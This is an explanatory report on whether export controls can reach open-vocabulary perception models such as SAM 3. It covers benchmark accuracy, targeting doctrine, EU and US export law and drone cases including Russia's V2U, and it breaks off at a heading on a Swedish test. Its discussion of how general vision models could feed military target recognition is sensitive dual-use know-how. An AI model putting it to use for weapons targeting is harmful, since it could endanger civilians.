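# Can export controls reach general-purpose perception models that find any object from a text prompt?

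## What are open-vocabulary perception models, and what do export controls do?

An open-vocabulary perception model is a computer vision system that locates objects in images or video from a text description or example image supplied by the user at the time of use. Export controls are laws that require companies and individuals to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments wrote most of these laws with identifiable products in mind, such as missiles, machine tools above a certain precision, and programs for recognising tanks. An open-vocabulary model can look for tanks, but it can also look for bicycles, ambulances and cracked roof tiles, because its developers trained it to connect pictures with words in general. Lawyers call goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses dual-use items, a description that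 fits many ordinary products. Open-vocabulary models are unusual among them because nobody has to decide what to look for until after the export.

### Fixed categories and free text

Object detection is the task of drawing a box around each object in an image and labelling it. Segmentation is more precise and marks the object's exact pixels with a "mask". The older kind of detector is closed-set, meaning its developer picks a list of categories, gathers labelled pictures of each, and trains the program to tell them apart. The size of the detector's final layer matches the number of categories, as *Open-vocabulary vs. Closed-set* (2024) explains. A detector trained on tanks, trucks and howitzers has no output for ambulances, so it will label an ambulance "truck" or detect nothing. Adding a category meant retraining the detector. According to *Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models* (2025),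 researchers used text to loosen that constraint.

An open-vocabulary detector replaces the fixed outputs with a comparison between text and image. A text encoder turns the user's words into a list of numbers, another part of the model turns each region of the image into a list of the same length, and the region's score measures how alike the two lists are. A closed-set detector typically scores region *r* for category *k* as *w*ₖ · *f*(*r*), where *f*(*r*) is the region's list and *w*ₖ is the set of weights that training fixed for that category. The open-vocabulary version uses *t*(*p*) · *f*(*r*) instead, where *t*(*p*) is the list for whatever phrase *p* the user types, so the user can change the phrase without retraining the model. Developers can also train on ordinary captioned pictures, which are far more plentiful than pictures that someone has labelled box by box.

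*A Survey on Open-Vocabulary Detection and Segmentation* (Zhu and Chen, 2023) defines open-vocabulary models by their ability to classify objects beyond a pre-defined list. Two similar terms cause confusion. An open-set recogniser only flags an unfamiliar object as "unknown", whereas an open-vocabulary model can name it (*Towards Open Vocabulary Learning*, 2023). "Zero-shot" describes using a model on a category or kind of image for which it has had no extra training.

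A current example is SAM 3, which Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, built at Meta, the company behind Facebook. Its user types a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", or draws a box around one example, and the model returns a mask for every matching object. In video clips of up to 30 seconds it also keeps a separate identity for each object from frame to frame. Instead of comparing lists only at the end, SAM 3 mixes the prompt into the image features earlier on, and it splits the question in two. One component estimates the probability that the named thing is anywhere in the picture. Others estimate, for each candidate region, the probability that it is a match if the thing is there. The final score is the product:

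score(region) = P(phrase is present in the image) × P(region matches | phrase is present)

If a user enters "ambulance" for a photograph of an empty field, the first factor should be close to zero, which lowers every region's score. The team trained the model for such cases with "hard negatives", plausible phrases that do not apply to the picture. The main image dataset holds 5.2 million images and 4 million distinct phrases. On an H200, a data-centre chip, the model processes an image with more than 100 detected objects in 30 milliseconds, and on video it runs in near real time with about five objects at once.

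Carion and colleagues did not design SAM 3 for long descriptions or for questions that need reasoning, though they show that pairing it with a language model helps with these. They recommend adding example images when the model misses some instances or the concept is rare. They list robotics, content creation, augmented reality, data annotation and science as uses. They also released the trained parameters, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. This makes SAM 3 an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

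Three people can type "tank", "ambulance" and "red pickup" into identical copies of an open-vocabulary model without changing the model file. A closed-set detector would need a category for each, including one for the colour.

### Where detection stops and targeting goes on

Armed forces use the term automatic target recognition (ATR) for software that finds things in sensor data. *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines ATR in the narrow sense as the unaided processing of sensor data to locate and classify targets. Targeting is much wider. It is the whole process of finding, identifying, tracking and deciding to strike something, and most of it does not involve images.

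American doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, which staff plan roughly three to four days ahead, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that nobody planned for. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the two differ in timing but not in substance. A perception model's role is easiest to see in the steps of dynamic targeting. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference guide, lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sequence grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts his prediction that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the earth's surface.

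| Step | What has to happen | What an open-vocabulary model does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Someone notices a possible target | Much of the work on imagery: it marks every match for a phrase |
| Fix | Staff establish where the object is and confirm what it is | Part: a position in the picture and a match to a phrase, without map coordinates or confirmation |
| Track | Sensors keep hold of the object as it moves | Part: it follows the object through video while the object stays in view |
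| Target | A commander or delegate chooses an effect and a weapon, checks the law and the rules of engagement, and approves or refuses | None |
| Engage | An operator or a weapon carries out the strike | None |
| Assess | Analysts judge what the strike achieved | Little: it can mark objects in later images |

A detector's output is easiest to mistake for a finding at the fix step. A region that matches "tank" may be an enemy tank, a friendly one, a museum piece or a wreck. Soldiers call confirming which it is "positive identification", and Italy entered a reservation to NATO (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine, to state that in dynamic targeting this happens at the fix step. A perception model's score can inform that judgement, but it carries no information about who owns the vehicle, whether its crew is surrendering, or who is standing behind it.

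Deliberate targeting requires even more information that images don't contain. The U.S. Air Force says planners need to know, among other things, the enemy's movements and vulnerabilities, its leaders' intentions and habits, and how power and communications networks work. Staff may also estimate collateral damage. Both commanders' staffs and aircrews must follow rules of engagement, the orders that set out when military units may use force.

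This division of labour holds while people or other software carry out the later steps. A manufacturer can also design a weapon in which a match triggers a strike with no person in between. The model in such a weapon does the same thing it did on a laptop. The weapon's designers made a match count as a decision to strike, and a lawyer classifying the model has to separate its function from that of the system around it.

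### What counts as an export, and who needs a licence

Exports can be electronic as well as physical. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the European Union's dual-use law, defines exports to include sending software or technology out of the EU by email or other electronic means, and making it available electronically to people outside. A researcher in Munich who emails a trained model to a colleague in Singapore has exported it, and so has one who puts it on a server that the colleague can reach. The exporter is whoever decides to send the software or make it available, whether an individual or a company.

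American law is similarly broad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for dual-use items. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". Showing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country also counts, as a "deemed export". Specialists call exports that involve no physical shipment intangible technology transfers, a category that includes nearly every transfer of an AI model.

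Most exports need no licence. An export can need one for two main reasons. The first is that the item is on a control list, an official list that defines items by technical parameters, such as a camera's sensitivity or a laser's power. Under the EU regulation, every export of a listed item requires authorisation, even to a buyer with a harmless purpose, though general licences cover many shipments to friendly countries.

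The other kind of export control is a catch-all, which requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. In the EU, this applies to items for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the missiles that carry them, and to parts for military goods that were exported illegally. It also applies to items for a "military end-use" in a country under an arms embargo, which includes building the item into something on a member state's military list. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities inform it of such a use. An exporter that already knows of one must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

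Both systems also have a publication exemption, which generally keeps published or public-domain software and technology outside export controls. Its conditions differ between jurisdictions and matter a good deal for open-weight models.

### How the regimes fit together

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including Russia and the United States, that has worked since 1996 to coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use items. Its members agree two lists by consensus. The Munitions List has 22 main entries for military items, including software and technology, and the other list covers dual-use goods and technologies in nine categories, from special materials to aerospace. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, each state applies the lists through its own law and decides whether to permit a given transfer. Exporters therefore apply to a national government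 for a licence, not to the Arrangement.

In the EU, the dual-use list is Annex I of the 2021 regulation, which combines the control lists of the Wassenaar, nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological regimes. It binds all member states directly, but national authorities issue the licences, and military goods fall under separate national lists. In the United States, the State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR, which apply to the "defense articles" and services on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's EAR cover nearly everything else, though BIS warns exporters that an item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a licence. Items without their own entry on the Commerce Control List are labelled EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence unless the destination, the user or the use is a problem.

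The Wassenaar lists change slowly because every change requires consensus, and since Russia's invasion of Ukraine some changes have been blocked. A Russian veto stopped several additions, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook chapter on events in 2025. In response, the EU and a growing number of states adopted their own controls on the same items. The common lists are therefore still central to the system, but a new entry for AI models would not strictly need Russia's consent, as long as enough governments agreed on what it should describe.

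### One model in three versions

Suppose a software company trains an open-vocabulary model for warehouse robots and video editors, with no military customer in mind, and posts the trained parameters on the internet. We call this the published model.

A second firm downloads the file and fine-tunes it, meaning it trains the model further on a smaller, specific set of examples, in this case labelled pictures of military vehicles. The fine-tuned model runs on the same code and has the same number of parameters, and only their values differ, so an official who opened both files would see two long lists of numbers.

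An arms manufacturer then puts a copy in a munition's guidance system. This copy is the installed model. The manufacturer may have used the fine-tuned file, or it may have found the published one good enough. If it used the published one, the file in the weapon is identical, bit for bit, to the one in the warehouse.

Export law relies heavily on purpose to sort such cases. The Wassenaar Munitions List covers items "specially designed for military use". Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explains that dual-use lists similarly control software they do not describe by its parameters if it was specially designed or modified for the development, production or use of a controlled item. They control technology only if it is "required" for that item's controlled performance. Brockmann adds that states interpret these tests differently. But under a note to the ITAR's policy on designating defence articles,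 reproduced in the law collection Lexaris, an article's intended use after export, military or civilian, does not by itself determine whether the rules apply to it.

Purpose is a workable test when the product shows what it was made for. A closed-set tank detector has its categories built in before export, and anyone can read them. Many arms producers also commission their own training data, which, in Brockmann's view, makes it easier to establish what the resulting software was for. A published open-vocabulary model offers no comparable evidence. Its purpose in each case comes from the phrase a user types, perhaps years after export, and the next user may type something else.

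Requiring a licence for any model able to find a tank, whatever its purpose, would cover the whole class, because the same ability finds school buses. SIPRI's Brockmann judges that controls on every transfer of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. If the rule instead depends on purpose, a published model probably falls outside it, even though the same file may end up in a weapon. A catch-all control addresses this concern more directly because it applies to the end use. But it works only if the exporter knows where the item is going or has been told by the authorities, and a company that posts a file for anyone to download usually doesn't know who is downloading it.

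## Can a text prompt really pick out any object?

Open-vocabulary models accept any phrase and return a score for it, but the boxes they draw may be wrong. On one set of satellite images, SAM 3 finds most airplanes from the word "airplane" but scores zero on the word "airport". An export rule based on what a model can find would need a way to measure that, and the results depend heavily on the pictures used.

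### From a phrase to a box

Developers make words and pictures comparable by training the text encoder and the image encoder together. They collect captioned images and adjust both encoders until each picture's list of numbers is close to the list for its own caption and far from the lists for other captions. Suppose each list had only two numbers. If "yellow bus" became (0.8, 0.6) and a region showing a bus became (0.6, 0.8), multiplying entry by entry and adding the results would give 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A region showing a tree, at (0.6, −0.8), would get 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Real lists are far longer. Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3's encoders on 5.4 billion pairs of images and text.

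A phrase that never appeared in a caption still gets a list of numbers, because the text encoder builds it from familiar words and parts of words. This makes the vocabulary open, but it also explains many of the errors. If most captions about churches came with photographs taken from the street, the list for "church" will lie close to those for steeples and doorways, and a church roof seen from above may match it poorly. In *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, Dabaja and Celik (2026) had SAM 3 choose among 30 labels for aerial photographs, and its combined score ranked "church" first for none of the 240 pictures of churches. They suggest that street-level training photographs explain this result, but they did not examine the model's internals to confirm it.

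SAM 3 scores up to 200 candidate objects for each phrase. Each score is the candidate's match probability multiplied by the presence probability, which is the probability that the named object is in the picture. Suppose a user types "ambulance" for a street scene, the presence probability is 0.9, and one candidate matches at 0.8. The score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so the user gets a mask around the ambulance. In a photograph of a car park with no ambulance, a white van might also match at 0.8. If the presence probability is 0.2, the van's score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the user gets no mask for it.

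Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would bring back the van, along with any real ambulances that had scored low. Carion and colleagues count only detections above 0.5 in their main results, because people who use a detector in practice have to choose a cut-off. The presence estimate depends strongly on training with hard negatives. In a smaller test version of the model, adding 30 of them per image raised the team's score for judging whether an object is present from 0.44 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

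Some phrases have no single right answer. "Mouse" may mean the animal or the device, and people disagree about what counts as "large". An early version of SAM 3 tended to return several conflicting readings, so the team trained two alternative versions of the final step and a classifier to choose between them. Each phrase is also a separate query, so the amount of computation rises with the number of things the user wants to find, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) points out.

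The research behind SAM 3 goes back to CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP matched whole pictures to text but did not locate anything within them. Other groups then transferred its abilities into detectors. One of these, Grounding DINO (2023), treated detection as finding the part of a picture that a phrase refers to. The developers of OWLv2, from the same year, used software to draw boxes on huge numbers of captioned web images and trained the model on the results. Meanwhile, Meta's first Segment Anything Model outlined whatever object a user clicked on, without naming it, and SAM 2 did the same in video. SAM 3 combined the two lines of work in November 2025. Meta's *New Segment Anything Models Make it Easier to Detect Objects* (2025) advertised a website where anyone could try it, with "no technical expertise needed".

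### Everyday photographs and specialised ones

Carion and colleagues built a benchmark of 207,000 distinct phrases to test SAM 3. On the most carefully labelled part, where three people annotated each image-phrase pair, SAM 3 scored 54.1 out of 100 and human annotators scored 72.8. The best earlier detector in the comparison, a version of OWLv2, scored 24.6. The score multiplies how reliably the annotator or model judges whether the object is present by how well the masks fit the real objects. SAM 3 trails people on both, with about 0.82 against 0.94 on the first and 66 against 77 on the second. People fall well short of 100 partly because the phrases are ambiguous.

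That lead is probably partly because much of SAM 3's training data came from the same labelling process as the benchmark. On COCO, an older dataset with 80 everyday categories, SAM 3 scored 56.4 and a rival, DINO-X, scored 56.0 in average precision, the field's standard measure, which also runs from 0 to 100. A detector scores higher when it ranks correct boxes above false ones, and a box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box closely enough. But COCO tests far fewer words than Meta's benchmark, and SAM 3 is designed for a large vocabulary. SAM 3 may therefore be slightly better than its rivals at finding cats and cars, and much better at finding the thousands of less common things that people might ask for.

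On RF100-VL, a collection of 100 specialised visual domains, SAM 3 scored only 15.2 when prompted with each dataset's own labels and given no further training. The small version of Grounding DINO, which is two years older, scored 15.7. Some of the labels are specialist terms that SAM 3 was never meant to handle, so its low score partly reflects the wording. After fine-tuning on ten examples per class, SAM 3 scored 36.5 and Grounding DINO 33.7. On a second collection with more familiar subjects, SAM 3 scored 61.0 before fine-tuning and 71.8 after.

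Carion and colleagues report that, without extra training, the model struggles with fine-grained concepts outside its usual material, such as aircraft types and medical terms, especially in niche kinds of image such as thermal pictures. Distinguishing types of aircraft and reading thermal images are both ordinary tasks for military recognition software, so the published model is weak at some of what an armed force would want from it. Plenty of other military work falls outside these weaknesses because it involves ordinary cameras and broad categories such as "truck".

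### The same models from above

Most captioned photographs on the web show things from eye level, and drones and satellites look down. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five open-vocabulary detectors on 3,592 aerial images with 80 categories and 86,558 labelled objects. None of the five had any extra training on aerial pictures. OWLv2 did best. It found 21,408 objects correctly, marked 47,058 things that were wrong, and missed 65,150. Three standard measures follow from those counts:

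precision = 21,408 / (21,408 + 47,058) = 0.313

recall = 21,408 / (21,408 + 65,150) = 0.247

F1 = 2 × 0.313 × 0.247 / (0.313 + 0.247) = 0.276

Precision is the share of a model's marks that are right, recall is the share of real objects it finds, and F1 combines the two, so a model needs both to score well. About two in three of OWLv2's marks were wrong, and it missed three in four objects. Tsourveloudis concludes that this performance might be good enough for search and rescue, where a person can weed out false alarms, but rules out unsupervised use. The other four detectors made fewer wrong marks mostly because they found very little. LLMDet, the second best, missed more than 92% of the objects.

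The label set explains part of this. It includes "vehicle" alongside "small car" and "passenger car", and it separates working chimneys from unused ones, so a model can draw a perfect box and still get the name wrong. Tsourveloudis measured the effect with Grounding DINO. When the model was given all 80 names at once, it found 218 objects and its F1 was 0.5%. When it was given only the names that applied to each image, 3.2 on average, and ran them one at a time, its F1 rose to 7.4%. Tsourveloudis takes this fifteen-fold gain as evidence that confusion between similar names is the main obstacle.

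The claim that a text prompt can pick out any object seems too strong. Even with the list of correct names supplied, Grounding DINO found only 3,409 of 86,558 objects, about 4%, so something other than competition between names stopped it from finding the rest. Dabaja and Celik ran a comparable check on SAM 3, discarding every detection for a category that was not in the image. Average precision rose only from 11.67 to 13.11. For SAM 3 at least, the larger difficulty is connecting the word to how the object looks from above.

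Tsourveloudis did not test SAM 3, but Dabaja and Celik did in a July 2026 study. They used DIOR, a set of satellite and aerial images with 20 categories, and prompted the model with the category names. SAM 3 reached an average precision of 11.67, compared with 56.4 on COCO's everyday photographs. It still beat the four other model families they tested. OWLv2 reached 9.40 at best, and Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and YOLOE all stayed below 2.5.

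When SAM 3 received a box around one real instance in the image instead of the word, its average precision rose to 67.35. Results differed widely between categories.

| Category in DIOR | Word alone | One example box, no word |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 60.2 | 66.5 |
| Stadium | 44.7 | 92.1 |
| Storage tank | 25.1 | 49.2 |
| Vehicle | 17.6 | 33.9 |
| Ship | 14.5 | 50.3 |
| Bridge | 1.3 | 39.0 |
| Airport | 0 | 92.4 |

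For the scores in the right-hand column, somebody had to find one airport in each image and draw a box around it, and the scores include the object inside that box. Many of these images probably had no second airport to find, so Dabaja and Celik decline to compare the column with other models' text-only results. The column does show that SAM 3 can outline an airport accurately when a person points to it, which suggests that the model has trouble connecting the word to the image.

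The left-hand column matters more for search, since someone scanning thousands of images does not know where the objects are. Airplanes score well there, perhaps because their cross shape is distinctive from any angle. That shape also causes errors, and in one image SAM 3 marked windmills as airplanes. With text alone, average precision was lower for small objects (5.1) than for large ones (18.8).

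### Military vehicles and unexploded bombs

There is less direct evidence on military subjects. Some comes from *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory. The team used an open-vocabulary detector, YOLO-World, to draw boxes in response to the single word "vehicle". A vision-language model, a chatbot-style system that accepts pictures, then named what was in each box. They divided the work this way because the detector could find unfamiliar vehicles but often gave them the wrong name. In their examples, it boxed a tank and a tractor but labelled neither correctly.

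Their main military test used 2,595 images of eight classes of vehicle at distances from 1,000 to 5,000 metres. The best models named about 74% of vehicles correctly at both 1,000 and 2,000 metres. Beyond 3,000 metres the best figure was about 36%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. The high scores came when the researchers gave the model a list of possible answers. Without the list, the best score at 1,000 metres was 67%, and the marking was generous because the team took the most frequent answer for each vehicle class as its correct label. Simulated rain on a separate set of synthetic images led to some odd errors, including a tank that OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled a boat. On thermal images the models' advantage over the plain detector shrank, which fits the weakness Carion and colleagues reported for SAM 3.

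All the vision-language models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and general models have improved a great deal since, so 74% is best read as a minimum for what published systems could do at close range. Better models may not prevent the fall with distance, because a vehicle at 5,000 metres may cover only a few pixels and a model cannot recover detail that the camera did not record.

Draper, a US non-profit laboratory that develops technology for the government, built a target recognition system by taking a publicly available open-vocabulary detector from 2023 and adding software that combines evidence from successive video frames. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the user defines the targets just before running the system, by writing a few sentences, supplying a few pictures,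 or both. The user needs no technical background and does not retrain anything.

The trial application was clearing unexploded munitions from airfields, in a competition run by the Office of Naval Research, the US Navy's research funder. Drones filmed a runway from 8 to 10 metres up. Draper's team wrote descriptions of six kinds of munition, one of which "looks like a baseball", and added example pictures. Over 21 runway layouts with 410 objects, the system reached an average F1 of 0.69, although the detector had not been trained on any of the six types.

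Accuracy varied widely between types. The munition described as a baseball scored 0.92. The system found only 28% of the 155-millimetre artillery shells, because they have few distinguishing features and their description also fitted other munitions. Conditions were favourable, with a low-flying camera over a flat and otherwise empty runway, so the test gives little evidence of how the system would perform on a cluttered landscape seen from a kilometre up. In a second example, the system was given a description of medical trucks and picked out two of them in a photograph that also contained very similar ordinary trucks. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because it is one photograph and the paper gives no error rate for the task.

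Little of Draper's system is specific to munitions, which may be the most important fact about it for export control. Its developers call it "application-agnostic" and say the same system could clear munitions one day and track vehicles the next. They designed it so that the detector can be replaced with a newer one. The current detector is an ordinary published research model. The military content is in the sentences and example pictures that the user supplies, and in the surrounding software. In 2024, Palladino and colleagues judged the software ready to deploy and had proposals with the US Defense Department for further uses. The system is a clearance tool, so it is not evidence of what fielded weapons use.

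### How much a little training adds

Fine-tuning a model takes fewer resources than building one, but how much it helps depends on what the model has to find. *Open-Vocabulary vs Supervised Learning Methods for Post-Disaster Visual Scene Understanding* (Michailidou, Angelidis and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-vocabulary models with purpose-trained ones on disaster images. It measured detection by average precision, under a lenient rule that accepts a box if it overlaps the true one by at least half. At finding people in aerial images, Grounding DINO scored 61.0 without extra training and 92.2 after a short round of fine-tuning. The best purpose-trained detector scored 94.7.

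For fire and smoke, the same fine-tuning raised Grounding DINO's score from 27.5 to 65.6, compared with 80.6 for the best purpose-trained detector. Outlining flood and earthquake damage was harder still. On images of earthquake damage, a system built on SAM 3 improved from 26.2 to 52.6, while the best purpose-trained model scored 80.0. Michailidou and colleagues conclude that purpose-training remains more reliable when the categories are fixed and labelled examples exist. The fine-tuning also used labelled data. The dataset behind the result for finding people, a single category, contains 1,365 images.

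Labelled data may become less of a constraint. Carion and colleagues held back every food and drink image while training one version of SAM 3. They then used SAM 3 to label new food images and a second set of AI models to reject bad labels. Training on these machine-made labels eventually worked as well as training on labels that people had checked, though it took more examples. Food suits this method because the web has so many photographs of it. The experiment does not show that the method would work for thermal images of rare vehicles, which are scarcer.

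Together, the tests support a narrower claim than "any object". Without extra training, a published model can reliably find common things with a recognisable shape, photographed from a familiar angle and reasonably close. A user can extend this range by drawing a box around an example, without changing the model file. Distinguishing similar types and working with unusual sensors or distant overhead views generally take further training, sometimes a lot of it. An armed force that wants to detect trucks in low-altitude drone video may need only the published file, but telling two models of tank apart in thermal images from five kilometres away would still require something close to a purpose-built recogniser.

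Uneven performance complicates any rule that sets a performance threshold. A regulator testing SAM 3 on satellite images would record a score of 60 for "airplane" and 0 for "airport". The score also depends on the wording of the prompt, the number of categories and whether a person has supplied an example. No single figure describes a detector the way resolution describes a camera sensor, and one round of fine-tuning can move a detector's score by 30 points or more.

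### What the models of 2026 change

Newer models have mostly made detection easier to run, with less computing power. The original SAM 3 tracked each object in a video separately, so following 64 objects in real time took eight data-centre chips. SAM 3.1, a March 2026 update, processes all of them together, which Meta says also improves accuracy in crowded scenes. *OPUS* (August 2026) presents a simpler detector that accepts both words and example images, and notes that developers can now use models such as SAM 3 to label large numbers of training images. Each published model therefore makes the next one easier to build, including for developers who could never afford to label data on Meta's scale.

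*Mirage* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model, released in November, that takes up about 22 megabytes, roughly the size of a handful of phone photographs. It has 51.3 million parameters, against about 850 million for SAM 3, and processes an image in 74 milliseconds on a Samsung Galaxy S26 phone. It generates a name, a box and a mask for each object it describes, and the names do not come from a fixed list of categories. A model this small can run on the device that holds the camera, without a network connection, so it may be exported inside a phone or a robot as well as by download.

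Detection is also becoming one ability among many in general models. In December 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released Molmo 3 as open-weight models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Ai2's *Molmo 3* describes them as combining the ability to locate things in images with three-dimensional perception and general understanding of pictures and video. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026) that the larger version beat OpenAI's much bigger GPT-6 Astra on 11 of 13 visual abilities in Ai2's own comparison. Ai2 recommends running the larger version on a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, which some high-end gaming computers have.

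Chat models are also gaining the ability to find objects from a text prompt. In the SAM 3 paper, Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 13.0 on Meta's benchmark, well behind SAM 3's 54.1. By July 2026, Skalski was testing OpenAI's general models on object detection and counting as well as reading text, in *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released* (2026), written for the computer-vision company Roboflow. Regulators writing a control on "object detection software" would have to specify whether it covers a chatbot that can also draw boxes around objects.

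None of the aerial or military tests described here included these newer models. Dabaja and Celik used the original SAM 3, and Ranasinghe and colleagues used chat models that are now more than two years old. Molmo 3 can estimate how far away an object is and recognise the same point from different viewpoints, which might help it cope with the change from street-level to satellite images. SAM 3's failure to find anything for the word "airport" may therefore not hold for newer models.

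## Do weapons already choose targets with general-purpose perception?

Weapons could find their own targets before open-vocabulary models existed. Israel's Harpy, a drone in service since the 1990s, can detect and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch, according to *Без втручання людей* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian technology news site InternetUA. The Harpy homes in on radio signals, so it doesn't need to recognise anything in a picture. A report that a drone chose its own target therefore doesn't establish what kind of software identified the target, which matters more for export control.

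A weapon's recognition software may be a model trained on military images to find a fixed list of targets, a public model fine-tuned on such images, or a published open-vocabulary model used unmodified, with a soldier typing in a phrase that names the target. Armies and manufacturers seldom disclose which kind they use, and outsiders can check very little.

### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and dives onto its target. On 9 June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) published what it had learned from captured examples. HUR said the drone's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", according to Hubina (2025), *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. Its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025,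 according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who works closely with the military and has inspected recovered drones, estimated that Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 a day by mid-May.

HUR found that the V2U's software runs on a small commercial computer, a Chinese-made board built around the Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells for running AI inside machines. The module shows that the drone could run a neural network in flight, but it can run whatever model its owner loads, so the hardware doesn't identify the model. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that many companies developing military AI use the same family of computers, including the Western drone makers Helsing and Skydio.

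An examiner who recovered the model file would learn more. If the model were closed-set, the file would at least show how many kinds of object the developers had in mind. That evidence could still mislead, because a developer using the simpler kind of open-vocabulary detector can convert a few chosen phrases into lists of numbers once and store them, and the model then scores regions just as a closed-set detector does. The file may also be unreadable. Ukrainian companies encrypt their onboard software because an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. By Hubina's account, HUR's disclosures about the V2U covered its construction, electronics and suppliers, but HUR may know more about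 the software than it published.

The other evidence is how the drones behaved. Beskrestnov reported that on 24 May seven V2Us formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived towards cars and people at a market. John Hardie suggests in Long War Journal that the software may be unable to tell some civilian targets from military ones, or that its developers may have set it to attack civilian vehicles because both armies drive them. Both explanations hold only if the drones identified the targets themselves, which is uncertain because an operator can also fly the V2U by hand over a mobile phone network. A more accurate detector would not necessarily help, because soldiers and civilians may drive identical cars.

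Sam Cranny-Evans of Calibre Defence thinks software could recognise howitzers and armoured vehicles fairly easily, because they look so unlike anything else nearby. He says outsiders don't know what the developers trained the V2U to attack. Beskrestnov suspected that the Russians were flying so many sorties to train the recognition software. Cranny-Evans accepts this only if they were recovering the drones or relaying their pictures back. If Beskrestnov is right, the V2U's recogniser was trained at least partly on battlefield images, which would make it purpose-built or fine-tuned. Nothing published shows where the recogniser came from or suggests that it takes text prompts.

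### Narrow models in Ukrainian drones

More is known about Ukrainian software because its makers have talked about it. A CSIS study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It covers developments up to about the end of 2024. Its sources had products to promote, but they were describing their own work, so nobody had to infer it from wreckage.

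Ukrainian developers mostly chose to train small models on small datasets. Small models run on cheap chips, and developers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. The pictures come from companies' battlefield operations, social media, and a large Ministry of Defence collection. Volunteers and private firms helped a ministry team called Avengers label that collection to a common standard. Vetted companies can train on a selection that matches their drone's camera and usual altitude, but they must do so inside a protected system and cannot take the data away.

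Avengers began in 2022 by training models on footage from fixed roadside cameras, which became much less useful once Russian vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads. Drone footage showed the same vehicles from new angles and at new sizes. The team found that several specialised models, each for one type of footage, were much more accurate than a single general one. This is the clearest testimony from a wartime user against general-purpose perception. But the team compared broad and narrow models that were both for military footage, and the comparison predates SAM 3 and later models.

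One company in the study, ZIR, sells a module that lets a strike drone detect targets automatically. Its model recognises target types that include infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans. ZIR trained it on open-source data, so the pictures may have been public even though the purpose was military. Such a model would need retraining to detect anything outside its training.

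Narrow models can be built from existing ones. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers increasingly reuse open-source vision software and existing models, particularly for expendable drones, where development costs matter as much as unit costs. This suggests that some weapons use models derived from public ones, though a general finding about the industry doesn't prove that any given drone does. Skydio instead adapted its own civilian software, which it built in 2014 to track athletes from consumer drones and later modified to find vehicles and other targets for reconnaissance. It has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

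In most of the strike drones that CSIS describes, a person picks the target. The pilot finds a truck on the video feed, confirms it and presses a switch, and the software flies the last stretch even if jamming cuts the connection. The software doesn't need a vocabulary of object names for this step, because it only has to follow the object the pilot selected. CSIS concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it made that year.

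That conclusion predates HUR's account of the V2U, and the numbers have grown since. Auterion, a drone software company, says it will supply Ukraine with 50,000 modules. Army Recognition's *Auterion's AI swarm drone strike test signals the future battlefield* describes the module as guiding a drone towards a target that the operator selected. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026), which relied on Auterion's press release, reports that in January 2026 one operator used the company's software to guide three armed drones to three separate targets on a Florida range. The advance was in how many drones one person could direct, and the test is not evidence about what the software could recognise.

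### The Swedish test

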